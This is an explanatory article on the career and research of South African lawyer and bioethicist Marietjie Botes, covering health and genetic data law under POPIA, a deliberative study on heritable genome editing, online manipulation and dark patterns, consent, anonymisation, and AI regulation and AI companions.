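# Marietjie Botes: career and research in health data, AI and neurotechnology law

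## Legal training, law practice and research posts

Marietjie Botes is a South African lawyer and bioethicist. She researches the law and ethics of health data, genetics and digital technology, and more recently of neurotechnology (devices that record from the nervous system or act on it). She worked as an attorney in Pretoria until 2019, when she moved into university research, and has since held posts in South Africa, Luxembourg and the United States.

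As of late 2026, Botes is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. The most recent dated evidence is the editorial *Legal and ethical reforms for neurotechnological advancements in the global south*, published on 29 September 2026, which she wrote as first author with Andrea Lavazza and Kimberly Ray. It gives her affiliation as the Pestilli Neuroscience Lab in the university's Department of Psychology. Franco Pestilli also leads BRIDGE (Brain Research International Data Governance & Exchange), a Wellcome Trust-funded project to develop governance frameworks for sharing brain data. BRIDGE's *About us* page lists Botes among the research staff as a postdoctoral fellow and Ray as project director.

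Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics gives Botes's full title in Texas as Postdoctoral Researcher in Data Governance, Bio- and Neurotechnology Law and Ethics, and says she leads research on the governance of brain and neural data. The centre also lists her as an affiliate. This seems to be a looser tie than a post, since the centre puts the Texas job first and the September editorial lists no Harvard affiliation for her.

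### Degrees

Botes has four law degrees from two universities. The dates given here come from African Scientists, an online directory of researchers. Her first two degrees were a BProc (1998) and an LLB (2000) from the University of Pretoria. The BProc (*Baccalaureus Procurationis*), which universities have since phased out, was an undergraduate degree for people who meant to become attorneys, the South African lawyers who advise clients directly and prepare their cases. The LLB, or Bachelor of Laws, is the general professional degree, and it also qualified its holders to train as advocates, who specialise in courtroom argument.

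Botes earned her two higher degrees from the University of South Africa (Unisa), a distance-learning university. She completed an LLM (Master of Laws) in 2004, specialising in intellectual property law, and her LLD (Doctor of Laws) is in biotechnology law. She was already practising by 2001, so she earned both degrees while working as an attorney.

The date of Botes's doctorate is uncertain. African Scientists gives 2018, while her University of Luxembourg staff page calls it a PhD and gives 2017. Both dates could be right if her thesis was accepted late in 2017 and the degree conferred in 2018, but neither profile explains the difference or gives the thesis title. Either way, she finished the doctorate a year or two before she left practice for research.

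### Law practice

Botes has practised as an attorney since 2001, according to her biographies on African Scientists and The Conversation, a news site written by academics for general readers. The two biographies share most of their wording, so they count as one source. She became a partner at Dyason Inc, a law firm in Pretoria, where she drafted, reviewed and advised on contracts for health, financial and biotechnology businesses, and advised more generally on biotechnology law. She also litigated and gave advice in health care, the life sciences and insurance. The biographies do not give the date she became a partner or identify any of her cases.

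Her contract work is probably the best indication of her later research interests. Biotechnology agreements commonly have to settle who owns the samples, the data and any resulting inventions, and who may pass them on. Botes took up much the same questions as a researcher in her work on data sharing, commercialisation and intellectual property in genetics. She has also written for practising lawyers. The legal publisher LexisNexis names her as a co-author of the title on human biological material in *Lawsa*, its encyclopedia of South African law.

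Botes probably practised law for about 18 years, counting from 2001. According to LexisNexis, she left practice for academia in 2019. Several profiles say she practised for 20 years. That figure may be rounded, or it may include either the training that South African attorneys complete before admission or the period up to April 2021, when she moved to Luxembourg.

### Research posts since 2019

Her first research post was in the Health Law and Bioethics group led by Donrich Thaldar at the University of KwaZulu-Natal. LexisNexis describes her as a senior postdoctoral researcher there; African Scientists and The Conversation leave out "senior". She worked on the regulation of genetic research, the privacy of health information, gene editing and stem cell therapy, and taught medical students medical law, human rights and ethical theories. During this period she also worked on a report on South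 Africa's response to COVID-19 and sat on a national panel on gene therapy.

In April 2021 Botes moved to Luxembourg to join the university's Interdisciplinary Centre for Security, Reliability and Trust (SnT). Her group there studies socio-technical cybersecurity, which considers how both a system's users and its code affect its security. Her interests still included gene editing and data ownership, but they widened after the move. The University of Luxembourg also lists medical devices, digital ethics and vulnerability disclosure (reporting security flaws to those who can fix them), and she was interested in the governance of location data in global health emergencies as well.

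Botes kept her KwaZulu-Natal affiliation when she left for Europe and held it alongside the Luxembourg post. For a time, she listed it as her primary affiliation.

By November 2023 Botes was project coordinator of REDSSA (Research for Ethical Data Science in Southern Africa) at Stellenbosch University, near Cape Town, according to a biography that DS-I Africa, a consortium for data science in African health research, published for its meeting that month. The project was part of the university's Division of Medical Ethics and Law. Her earlier university posts had been research posts. The biography is the earliest dated profile to include among her interests brain-computer interfaces, which are devices that read brain signals to control a machine or send signals to the brain. It lists them under digital health, next to online manipulation and its effect on fundamental rights. This suggests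 that she became interested in the brain through digital ethics and medical devices, some time before she joined a neuroscience laboratory.

Author notes on papers from 2025 and 2026 list a second Stellenbosch affiliation, the Centre for Research on Evaluation, Science and Technology (CREST). The Texas affiliation had also appeared by January 2026.

| Date | Post or affiliation | Institution | Basis for the date |
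|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Postdoctoral researcher, Health Law and Bioethics group | University of KwaZulu-Natal | Stated by LexisNexis and African Scientists; affiliation continued alongside later posts |
| April 2021 | Postdoctoral researcher, SnT | University of Luxembourg | Stated by the University of Luxembourg; end date not given |
| By November 2023 | Project coordinator, REDSSA | Stellenbosch University | Inferred from the DS-I Africa meeting biography; start date not given |
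| 2025 and 2026 | CREST | Stellenbosch University | Inferred from author notes |
| By January 2026 | Postdoctoral researcher, BRIDGE project | University of Texas at Austin | Inferred from author notes; still current on 29 September 2026 |

The inferred dates are approximate because a paper can take many months to be published, and its author note may show where someone worked when they submitted it. The overlap between CREST and Texas could therefore mean that Botes held both affiliations at once, or that papers listing her earlier affiliation were published after she moved.

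### Memberships

Botes is an elected member of the Academy of Science of South Africa, the official national academy, which advises the government on scientific questions. DS-I Africa reported the membership in November 2023, and the HMS Center for Bioethics repeats it. In February 2020, the Academy had separately invited her to join the gene therapy panel.

The Harvard centre also lists her as a board member of ARRIGE, the Association for Responsible Research and Innovation in Genome Editing, and as South Africa's representative in the African Bioethics Network. LexisNexis adds work with the Network of African Science Academies and with a gene editing working group of Africa Harvest. These roles all come from biographical profiles, which are usually supplied by the person described, and the profiles don't give terms of office. Much of this work concerns genetics, although her current job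 is about brain data.

### The Protection of Personal Information Act

Much of Botes's South African work depends on the Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA), the country's general data protection law. South Africa had no specific data protection legislation before it. Parliament passed the Act in 2013, but most of its provisions took effect only on 1 July 2020, and a one-year grace period delayed enforcement until 1 July 2021 (Gooden and Thaldar, 2024, *The proposed Code of Conduct for Research in South Africa*). The delay gave the state time to set up an enforcement body, the Information Regulator, and everyone else time to comply. Botes had left legal practice by then, so she has dealt with the Act in force mainly as a scholar.

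POPIA gives effect to the constitutional right to privacy and balances it against the right of access to information. It places duties on the "responsible party", whoever decides why and how to process personal information, and gives rights to the "data subject", the person whom the information concerns. A responsible party must meet eight conditions:

- accountability;
- limits on processing, which must be reasonable and not excessive;
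- a specified purpose;
- limits on further processing for other purposes;
- information quality, so that records are complete and accurate;
- openness towards the data subject;
- security safeguards;
- participation by data subjects, who may see their information and have it corrected or deleted.

The Act classes health data, like biometric data, as special personal information, which nobody may process unless an exception applies. Gooden and Thaldar stress that this protection applies in addition to the ordinary rules. A researcher who wants to use patients' records therefore needs one of the section 11 justifications required for any personal information, as well as an authorisation under section 27. Consent can supply that authorisation, but it must be specific, which in research means that people agree to a defined study and not to research in general. The Act also contains exceptions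 for research, so a scientist who reuses old records may not need fresh consent.

The Act leaves open the harder question of when data stop being personal. Suppose one researcher replaces the names in a dataset with codes, keeps the key and sends the coded file to a colleague. POPIA still governs the colleague's copy if the test is whether anyone could identify the people in the file, because the first researcher holds the key, but not if the test is whether the colleague could. Gooden and Thaldar favour the second test, arguing from the Act's research exception, which lets scientists publish de-identified data while keeping the identifiable originals. Under that test, the same data can be personal for one researcher and not for another. In 2024 they knew of no South African case law on the point.

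The Academy of Science set out to answer such questions in a code of conduct for research, which would bind researchers once the Information Regulator approved it. It issued drafts in 2021 and 2022 and submitted a third in April 2023. Gooden and Thaldar thought the third draft fixed several problems. For example, it dropped the idea that consent could be broad, and it no longer relied on the European Union to judge which countries protect data well enough to receive South African records. They still wanted changes before approval, including guidance on the coded-file problem and on the commercial use of research data.

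*Regulatory challenges of digital health*, a 2025 article on mental health apps in South Africa, identifies a significant gap in how sensitive data are managed when several parties share them under contract. Many of the apps also ask for consent through long, complex terms of service that people with little digital experience struggle to follow. The article proposes short plain-language notices before the detailed terms, consent forms in all the major South African languages, and separate choices for each type of data.

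## Health data, genetics and public advice in South Africa

Botes did much of her work on South African genetics law with Thaldar's group at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, where she also worked on data sharing and commercialisation, according to The Conversation. The group's members usually publish together, often with Thaldar as first author, so it is hard to attribute any one argument to Botes.

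Botes has written repeatedly with the same co-authors, including Bonginkosi Shozi, Amy Gooden, Julian Kinderlerer and Beverley Townsend, a lawyer at the University of York with a background in corporate law and risk. Townsend's University of York staff profile, *Bev Townsend*, lists eight publications with Botes, and Thaldar also co-wrote seven of them. Two of the eight, both from 2022, are a template contract for transferring data and a memorandum explaining it.

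### Who profits from health data

The template addressed a problem that Botes had described a year earlier with two people outside the group: Antonel Olckers, who runs the company DNAbiotec, and Melodie Labuschaigne, a law professor at Unisa. In *Data Commercialisation in the South African Health Care Context* (2021), the three argue that people give up their data in exchange for many free services and rarely know what the data are worth. Companies bundle their terms, so a customer cannot accept one clause and refuse another. A single pharmacy purchase reveals little, but a company that combines many such records can predict what someone will buy, including genetic tests.

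Genetic data are a special case because relatives share them. The authors call these data "evergreen" for an insurer. When a customer's children apply for cover years later, the insurer can compare their applications with the parent's diagnosis and draw conclusions about the children's health. A leak can harm even relatives who never took a test.

South African legislation does not provide for ownership of genetic information. This matters when, for example, a laboratory adds a woman's genetic heart test result to a large dataset and a diagnostics company offers to pay for access. Botes and colleagues rely on what they describe as general practice, under which the woman owns her stored DNA unless an agreement provides otherwise, a biobank only looks after it, and the researchers who extract the information own that information. They cite a 1988 American statement and British research guidance,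 which would not bind a South African court. In introducing Thaldar's work on data ownership, the technology news site TechCentral similarly says that POPIA gives people rights over their information but does not expressly address who owns it.

The laboratory has a stronger claim under copyright law. The Copyright Act of 1978 treats tables and compilations of computer data as literary works. The authors take this to mean that whoever creates a curated genetic dataset holds copyright in it and may copy, publish or transmit it, while the patient has no share in that right. They accept that this is lawful but find it ethically contentious, because nobody can anonymise a full genome.

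Copyright does not exempt the laboratory from privacy law. The authors argue that the woman would have to consent specifically to commercial use, so her agreement to the test would not cover the sale. If the company is abroad, POPIA also requires a law, binding corporate rules or an agreement that protects her data about as well as POPIA does. The authors doubted that either American or Chinese law met that standard. Their assessment of China was soon out of date because China adopted a general data protection law eight days after the article appeared.

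Insurers can get her result more easily. POPIA lets them process health information to assess a risk, unless the customer objects, or to carry out an insurance contract. The rule for inherited characteristics is stricter and requires a serious medical interest or a historical, statistical or research need. The authors fear that an insurer could get around this by claiming that a genetic test informs a customer's care plan, and then stretching "care" to include its healthy-lifestyle programme. They name no insurer that has tried this.

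Their main real case concerns the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain. In 2013 the institute received blood samples and data from South African research sites. The donors had consented to research on population history and human evolution. A whistleblower later revealed that the institute was negotiating with Thermo Fisher Scientific to turn the data into microarrays, a cheaper form of genetic testing than whole-genome sequencing. The donors had not agreed to this, and no data transfer agreement provided for commercial use. The South African researchers demanded the samples and data back, and the institute publicly defended itself.

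Botes and colleagues therefore want a transfer agreement whenever health or genetic data leave the country. POPIA has no rules on what such agreements must contain, so they would borrow from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and add a promise not to re-identify anyone. They also ask the Information Regulator to list countries with adequate protection, and they want the public to learn what its data are worth. They suggest that blockchain could record consent and ownership as samples change hands. The concluding recommendations would put the woman in the example in a better position to refuse a sale, but they do not include a share of the profits for patients.

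### Moving research data into business

In 2023 Townsend, Gooden, Botes and Thaldar examined the same trade from the researcher's side. They point out that South African policy is for research to contribute to the economy. A 2008 statute requires institutions to protect and commercialise intellectual property from publicly financed research. A university may therefore have a legal duty to commercialise its results while POPIA limits what it can do with the underlying data.

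If the woman had given her blood for a heart study instead of her own treatment, section 13 of POPIA would require the researchers to have a specific purpose and to make her aware of it. Under section 15, any later use must be compatible with that purpose. Compatibility depends on the relationship between the old and new purposes, the type of information, the effect on her, how the researchers collected the information and any contract with her. The four authors conclude that selling the data will normally fail this test if the original purpose was only research. POPIA's research exception allows a company's data to be reused for research, but it does not allow research data to be reused for business.

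The researchers could still ask the woman to consent to a defined commercial use, contacting her again if the original form did not cover it. They could also remove her identity from the data so that nobody could restore it. This would take the data outside POPIA, although the authors question whether it is possible with genetic data. Finally, they could use information that is in a public record or that she has deliberately made public. The authors see promise in this last option and point to Auria, a Finnish biobank, as a model.

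The public route is the weakest part of their argument. Health data are special personal information, so the researchers must satisfy section 27 as well as section 15. The matching exception in section 27 covers what the woman herself has made public, but not everything in a public record. If she published her genome, she would also expose her relatives, a problem Botes and her co-authors raised in 2021.

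Both articles make specific consent the main safeguard for commercial use. In 2021 Botes and her co-authors worried mostly about exploitation, whereas the 2023 authors treated commercialisation as a public goal and mostly discussed the legal position. They wanted the Academy of Science's draft code of conduct to explain how data may move from research into business and to include sample wording for consent forms. They expected the objection that selling data is not research and so does not belong in a research code, and answered that researchers make decisions about research and commercialisation together.

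The Academy, known as ASSAf, has since issued a compliance framework (ASSAf, 2024) that explains to researchers how to follow POPIA. An approved code would be legally binding, but ASSAf's *FAQs POPIA Framework* (2025) confirms that the framework is not.

Botes seems to have changed her position on whether POPIA could allow broad consent, the main published disagreement over consent in this group of papers. In 2019 she co-authored an article, led by Ciara Staunton, which argued that it could. Thaldar and Townsend published a response in 2020, and three years later Botes joined them in calling the broad reading incorrect.

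### A public deliberation on genome editing

The group's most contested subject is heritable genome editing, which alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that passes to later generations. In 2020 Thaldar, Botes, Shozi, Townsend and Kinderlerer proposed five principles for South Africa: regulate the technique instead of banning it, apply the usual standard of safety and efficacy, leave room for non-therapeutic uses, respect parents' reproductive autonomy and promote equal access. Shozi then led Botes and other co-authors in a response that gave a South African perspective on the World Health Organization's draft governance framework for genome editing. Exaly's publication list, *Marietjie Botes* (2024), lists the response as published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2022.

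The group next turned to public opinion. Thaldar, Townsend and colleagues (2021), with Botes as third author, set out the plan in *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing*. Participants would study the subject and debate it with one another before the final vote, rather than give their first reactions as in an opinion poll.

*A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing* (Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a study that recruited participants through Facebook advertisements. The advertisements drew 2,474 registrations, of which 1,205 were eligible. Candidates then read background material and took an online exam that required a perfect score. Some took it more than 100 times, so the researchers kept only the 70 who passed within ten attempts. From these they selected 30, drawing at random from the less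 common categories of race, gender, age, education and belief. One person withdrew, and the remaining 29 received R1,800 each.

The participants met on Zoom on three consecutive evenings to discuss preventing inherited conditions, creating immunity to disease and enhancing traits such as intelligence. Each evening they talked in small groups, reported to the full meeting, and then repeated the process in new groups before voting. The 13 proposals all assumed that editing was safe and effective. Participants could vote to allow each one always, under certain conditions or never. They also voted a week before the meetings and a week after. The table gives the share who would always allow editing for seven of the purposes. The p-value is the probability of a shift in votes at least as large as the one observed if deliberation had made no difference.

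| Purpose of editing | Week before | Week after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a serious inherited disease | 65% | 93% | 0.033 |
| Prevent a less serious one, such as asthma | 24% | 38% | 0.18 |
| Prevent deafness or blindness | 66% | 79% | 0.405 |
| Prevent albinism | 21% | 28% | 0.405 |
| Prevent Down's syndrome | 45% | 79% | 0.018 |
| Give immunity to tuberculosis | 38% | 59% | 0.019 |
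| Give immunity to HIV/Aids | 41% | 59% | 0.127 |

A week after the meetings, only 7% opposed editing for immunity to tuberculosis and 17% for immunity to HIV. Opposition to editing for immunity to Covid-19 had risen from 24% to 41%, and a narrow majority opposed it for colds and flu. Clear majorities also opposed editing for talent, personality, sexual orientation or appearance. Participants cared most about how serious a condition was. Tuberculosis is South Africa's leading cause of death, and participants often mentioned what the epidemics cost the health system. Most would allow editing to prevent albinism only alongside campaigns against its stigma.

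The evidence for shifts in opinion is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern. Three shifts pass the usual 5% threshold, but none would survive a standard correction for testing 13 proposals. Thaldar and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not a representative sample, yet they present the result as the considered opinion of the South African public. A group of 29 volunteers who had studied for an exam is weak support for that claim. Eight were atheists or agnostics and only ten were Christians, in a mostly Christian country, which could have affected the group's views on embryos.

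### The dispute over the 2024 guidelines

The researchers used these results to call for changes to national ethics guidelines, which at the time prohibited research on heritable editing. In May 2024 the National Health Research Ethics Council issued new guidelines that opened a path for such research. Thaldar's group argued that the law already allowed heritable editing. Jantina de Vries of the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab called this claim controversial in *The Legal and Ethical Debate on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2024), and the University of Cape Town's *Let's not move fast and break things* (2025) cites her view that most South African legal scholars find the group's reading unconvincing. In November 2024 the Council confirmed that heritable editing remained illegal, as Metelerkamp (2024) reported in *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is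 still illegal in SA*.

The disagreement is mainly about section 57 of the National Health Act of 2003. It has one prohibition on manipulating genetic material and another on activities such as splitting embryos, followed by the words "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". In *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025), with Botes as fifth of six authors, argue that those words limit both prohibitions. Otherwise, they say, the Act would outlaw DNA sequencing and IVF, although other regulations plainly assume that IVF is legal.

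Ramsay, Pepper, De Vries and two colleagues (2025) replied in *Heritable human genome editing in South Africa* that the real issue is whether anyone may create live births, not whether research is permissible. Botes and the same five co-authors defended the guidelines in a letter, *In defence of South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines* (Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, 2025). Botes's group says the critics replied that Parliament's intention mattered more than the layout of the section.

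The group has the stronger argument on cloning, but there is another legal obstacle to live births. The Act lets the health minister permit research on embryos no more than 14 days old. Thaldar and colleagues argue that this limit stops applying once an embryo is in the womb, because the study then becomes research on the pregnant woman. They cite no judgment that decides the point, and a court could instead treat a trial that begins with an edited embryo as embryo research throughout.

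The critics also objected that the deliberation had asked people to assume that editing was safe and effective. That assumption helps to isolate the ethical question, but it removes the most immediate objection, since the group itself accepts that current methods are neither safe nor efficient enough for use in people. The six authors go further than the participants, most of whom had voted against editing for intelligence or athletic ability. They argue that the constitution would entitle parents to make such edits once this was safe, by analogy with a High Court ruling against a ban on choosing a baby's sex for non-medical reasons.

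The Council repealed the guidelines in 2025 and promised further consultation. Thaldar, Botes and their co-authors blame political pressure, but they concede that the Council had consulted only registered research ethics committees and had not defined how safe editing would need to be. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet conducted a nationally representative survey on the subject. *Public opinion survey on heritable human genome editing in South Africa*, a protocol for a new survey, appeared in January 2026.

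### National advisory work

One of the critics, Michael Pepper, had probably worked with Botes before. Pepper, a stem cell researcher at the University of Pretoria who co-wrote the 2025 editorial, appears to be the Michael Pepper who chaired the Academy of Science's gene therapy panel. The panel's task was a consensus study, in which experts work towards agreed findings, on the ethical, legal and social issues of gene therapy in South Africa. Botes concentrated on gene editing, justice between generations, and commercialisation and intellectual property in cell and gene therapies, according to The Conversation.

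Botes also contributed to the COVID-19 Country Report, a review of how South Africa carried out its pandemic measures. The National Research Foundation, the planning and monitoring department and the Government Technical Advisory Centre appointed her to the expert groups leading it. Her biography in The Conversation, written while the work was in progress, describes her as leading and writing the human rights and legal part of the review of government leadership, institutions and state capacity. A later LexisNexis profile credits her more narrowly with the section on the pandemic's impact on human rights, and is probably the better guide to what she finally wrote.

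## Consent, online manipulation and AI

Botes's research group in Luxembourg, the Interdisciplinary Research Group in Socio-technical Cybersecurity (IRiSC), probably wanted a lawyer because many of its questions were partly legal. For example, whether a website has tricked someone into handing over personal data depends on how the page works, how people react to it and what the law accepts as consent. According to her University of Luxembourg staff page, her research is at the intersection of science, technology, law and ethics.

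Two projects supported her work on online manipulation. Decepticon, funded by the Luxembourg National Research Fund, studied deceptive patterns online, and LEADS (Legality Attentive Data Scientists) was a European Union training network. Decepticon also funded three of her later co-authors, Arianna Rossi, Anastasia Sergeeva and Lorena Sánchez Chamorro. According to CSAuthors, a database of computer science publications, Botes's papers from 2022 also covered the ethics of ransomware research and brain-computer interfaces.

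### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Her main article from this period, *Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior* (Botes, 2022), which she wrote alone, tries to separate acceptable online persuasion from manipulation. It starts with the business model of social media. Platforms sell predictions about their users' behaviour to advertisers, so they have a reason to keep people scrolling. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had argued that code regulates people online much as law does offline, and that four forces shape behaviour: design, markets, social norms and law. Botes thinks norms and law are missing from social media, which leaves design and markets to shape behaviour there.

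She then distinguishes four kinds of influence:

- **Persuasion** appeals openly to people's judgement and leaves the decision to them. Her example is an advertisement for lower-fat fries, which a health-conscious customer can still refuse.
- **Coercion** narrows the acceptable options, as when pop-ups make a website so frustrating that a visitor subscribes just to get rid of them.
- **Deception** relies on false information or half-truths. A scammer who takes payment for a product that doesn't exist is deceiving the buyer.
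- **Manipulation** is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. A shop manipulates its customers if it hurries them by stressing how few items are left when they cannot check the true number.

The shop example shows how hard it is to keep these categories apart. If the shop lies about its stock, it is deceiving people by Botes's definition, but if it tells the truth, it is hard to say what it has hidden.

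Botes's argument about autonomy comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody should use another person merely as a means. For Botes, respecting people means letting them share in the goal of whatever someone does to them. They need enough information to choose and the chance to weigh their options against their own values. Because those values can change, a single click of agreement cannot count as permanent consent.

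Some obstacles to a good decision come from outside, such as disguised advertisements, and others from within, such as stress. Botes argues that the ethical problem arises when the two combine. An algorithm might reach someone at a weak moment, withhold information and apply pressure tailored to that weakness. As people grow used to a platform, they also pay less attention to its influence.

Botes extends the argument to democracy, which is based on the idea that citizens can govern themselves. Her main example is Cambridge Analytica, which collected data on about 87 million Facebook users to target political advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. The case shows an attempt at mass manipulation, but she offers no evidence that the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

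The article's introduction promises to explain how to protect autonomy as a formal human right. In the end, however, Botes proposes neither a new right nor a new law. She thinks the existing ethical principles are sufficient and that designers lack a practical way to apply them. Her remedy is a set of five questions about a technology:

1. Do users know its aim, or how it may influence them?
2. Can they consciously weigh their options against their own values?
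3. Does it exploit a psychological, emotional or behavioural weakness?
4. Does it treat the user as a resource for reaching a fixed goal, or let the user decide the outcome?
5. Does the user keep control of the decision?

She comes closest to a legal argument when she says that hidden manipulation breaches the GDPR's fairness and transparency requirements, because platforms know far more than their users about the data they collect. She does not say who should apply the five questions, how many bad answers make a technology unethical or what should happen to a company that fails.

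The link between manipulation and lost autonomy is also disputed. Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. Botes agrees that manipulation does not always take away people's autonomy, but replies that the danger is influence that is hidden and goes against their values. That reply is less useful if, as *(Online) manipulation* (2021) argues, manipulation is sometimes overt. For example, shoppers may recognise a countdown timer as a trick and still hurry.

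Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that standard accounts of manipulation assume a manipulative intention or attitude, but in many cases nobody can identify one behind an algorithm's choice of posts and advertisements. This makes Botes's questions about aims and goals harder to answer. The problem is smaller for her questions about options and control, because they concern the effect on the user.

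### Who is vulnerable to deceptive design

Deceptive design patterns, or dark patterns, are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Botes contributed to two papers on them in 2024. One, listed by CSAuthors, examines existing classifications of dark patterns from the perspective of ISO 29100, an international privacy standard. The other is about who is most at risk, and it covers how badly a design might hurt someone, which her five questions barely address.

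*Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?* (Rossi, Carli et al., 2024) has six authors. A note in the article credits Botes, Rossi, Rachele Carli and Angelica Fernandez equally as main authors of the section on European law. Rossi and Sánchez Chamorro wrote most of the general account of vulnerability. The article also lists Botes at CREST, so her affiliation with the Stellenbosch centre began by October 2024.

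The six authors treat vulnerability as a kind of risk that combines how likely a design is to influence someone with how severe the harm would be. Both depend on the person's state and circumstances, their surroundings, and the wider market and law. The authors reject two common views, that everybody is equally vulnerable because everybody has cognitive biases, such as the tendency to leave default settings alone, and that vulnerability belongs to fixed groups, above all children.

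The evidence on age supports them. Rossi and colleagues cite an experiment in which younger people were more likely to fall for some designs, such as products slipped into a shopping basket, and a survey in which older people had more trouble recognising manipulative designs. Teenagers may know that a "last one left" notice in a video game is false and still buy the item to belong to the group that has it, so better information would not help them much.

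A fitness app shows why severity matters. By default, it showed users' locations to other users nearby so that they could meet and encourage one another. This reduced most users' privacy, but it could endanger someone who had fled a violent partner by revealing their home address and regular running route. Botes's 2022 questions would help identify the lack of information and control, but her question about exploitation would probably not reveal the danger, because the designers meant to make exercise sociable.

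European law has begun to take such differences into account. The GDPR singles out children, but it also requires organisations to assess how likely and how severe the risks of their data processing are. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It also requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks their designs create for society. The Act's definition of dark patterns covers designs that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect", which avoids the need to prove intention. However, the ban is narrow because it excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or consumer law, which include most dark patterns.

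Rossi and colleagues favour a general duty to design products and interfaces fairly, an idea already under discussion in consumer law. Companies would assess risks before releasing a product and involve the people most likely to be harmed. Designers, who can already copy bad patterns, would also have libraries of fair ones to use.

The best practical objection is that if vulnerability changes with mood, money and family circumstances, a company cannot foresee every combination, and continuous assessment could cost more than the business will bear. The authors concede this and add that safeguards on single products may fail as long as the advertising market rewards manipulation. They want standard methods and economic incentives, but they do not say how large a risk would make a design unlawful. *Resisting the “Matrix”*, a later study by Sánchez Chamorro (2025), found that participants had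 come to regard manipulative designs as normal but also had ways of resisting them.

### Consent and anonymisation

Dark patterns often target consent, which many websites rely on when they collect personal data. Botes wrote two workshop papers on consent as sole author. *The Relevance of Consent in the Digital Age* (Botes, 2023) considers the origins of consent and whether it suits digital use. In a follow-up later that year, she concluded that consent does not adequately protect personal data. Consent developed in medicine to protect people's bodies, first during treatment and later in research, and the digital world adopted the same principles.

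In the follow-up, Botes is especially critical of consent receipts, which record what a person has agreed to online. She argues that designers wrongly modelled them on sales receipts and commercial contracts, and so made the ethical and legal requirements of consent futile. Proof that somebody clicked a button does not show that they understood the request or could reasonably have refused.

The law can correct some of this. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, because the user has not made an active choice. But Rossi and colleagues cite studies in which the design of cookie banners sharply increased the number of people who agreed, and note that some websites install cookies whatever the user chooses. Longer explanations can tire readers and make matters worse. Consent therefore works best when the request is short and specific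 and people can refuse without penalty, so it does little to protect an employee whose employer requires the software.

This scepticism is in tension with Botes's South African work, in which she and her co-authors made specific consent the main safeguard for selling research data. The two positions are partly compatible, because a researcher who contacts a blood donor about one defined sale is much more like a doctor seeking permission than a website showing a cookie banner. But once a company has combined the donor's data with many other records, the donor is in much the same position as any other internet user.

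In Europe, as under POPIA, anonymised data can be used without consent. *Techniques to Achieve Anonymization of Health Data*, a 2023 conference paper that CSAuthors lists under Botes's name, examines when such techniques are legally sufficient. Under the GDPR, data is anonymous if no one could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. No technique achieves this in every case, because the result depends on the dataset and on what else people know.

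K-anonymity is a common technique that makes each person in a dataset look the same as several others. If a hospital wants to publish patients' ages, postcodes and diagnoses, deleting the names is not enough, because a village may have only one 47-year-old patient. The hospital can replace exact ages with five-year bands and postcodes with districts, so that at least five patients share each combination and nobody can pick out the 47-year-old's record from age and place alone.

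The data could still fail the legal test. If all five patients in one group have HIV, a neighbour who knows that the 47-year-old is in the dataset learns the diagnosis without finding the exact record. The hospital would have to make the groups larger or more varied, or remove the diagnosis, and each step would make the data less useful for research. Botes and her co-authors recognised in 2021 that genetic data are even harder to anonymise.

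### AI regulation and AI companions

Botes has done most of her work on AI regulation with co-authors. In 2023, she and Beverley Townsend published an article on smart and connected technologies in South Africa. The legal section of the 2024 vulnerability article covers the European Union's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans systems that do so by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

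Rossi and colleagues welcome the reference to people's situations but think the ban on manipulation is unclear. Designers give voice assistants humanlike voices to make them easier to use. Read literally, the ban could cover almost any AI system because of this kind of mild deception, and only the severity of the harm would determine whether the system was legal. But the harm from subtle influence is hard to measure. Rossi and colleagues also doubt that telling people they are dealing with a machine is enough to prevent manipulation.

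*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) examines AI systems that act as friends, tutors or romantic partners. Botes, listed with her KwaZulu-Natal affiliation, is one of its 62 authors, who come from philosophy, psychology, law and other fields. The paper has no breakdown of who wrote which part, so its conclusions are not evidence of her personal views.

Its main idea is that good behaviour depends on the relationship. A chatbot working as a maths tutor could reasonably decline to discuss personal matters with a lonely user who asks for comfort, but a mental health chatbot would be wrong to do so. Earp and colleagues describe human relationships in terms of four cooperative functions, and people expect a different mix of these from a parent than from an employer.

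| Function | What it does between people | What changes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Meets needs without expecting anything specific in return | The system never tires, but it has no concern of its own for the user |
| Transaction | Keeps exchanges fair over time | The system needs no payment; the real exchange is with the company |
| Hierarchy | Coordinates people with unequal authority | The system arguably cannot take moral responsibility, though users may defer to its competence |
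| Mating | Helps people find and keep sexual partners and, ultimately, have children | The system can imitate desire or attachment but does not feel it |

The table reflects the authors' assumption that AI systems are not conscious and will not be in the near future.

The company behind the system complicates all four functions. Earp and colleagues compare the company to parents who hire a nanny. The parents control the terms of the job, but they also care about the child and would try to make it easier for the child if the nanny had to leave. An AI company has no such built-in concern for its users. When an update to the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from returning sexual advances, some users said they had suffered real harm. A company may also profit from users' data or encourage them to become dependent. Companies have less control over open models that people run on their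 own computers.

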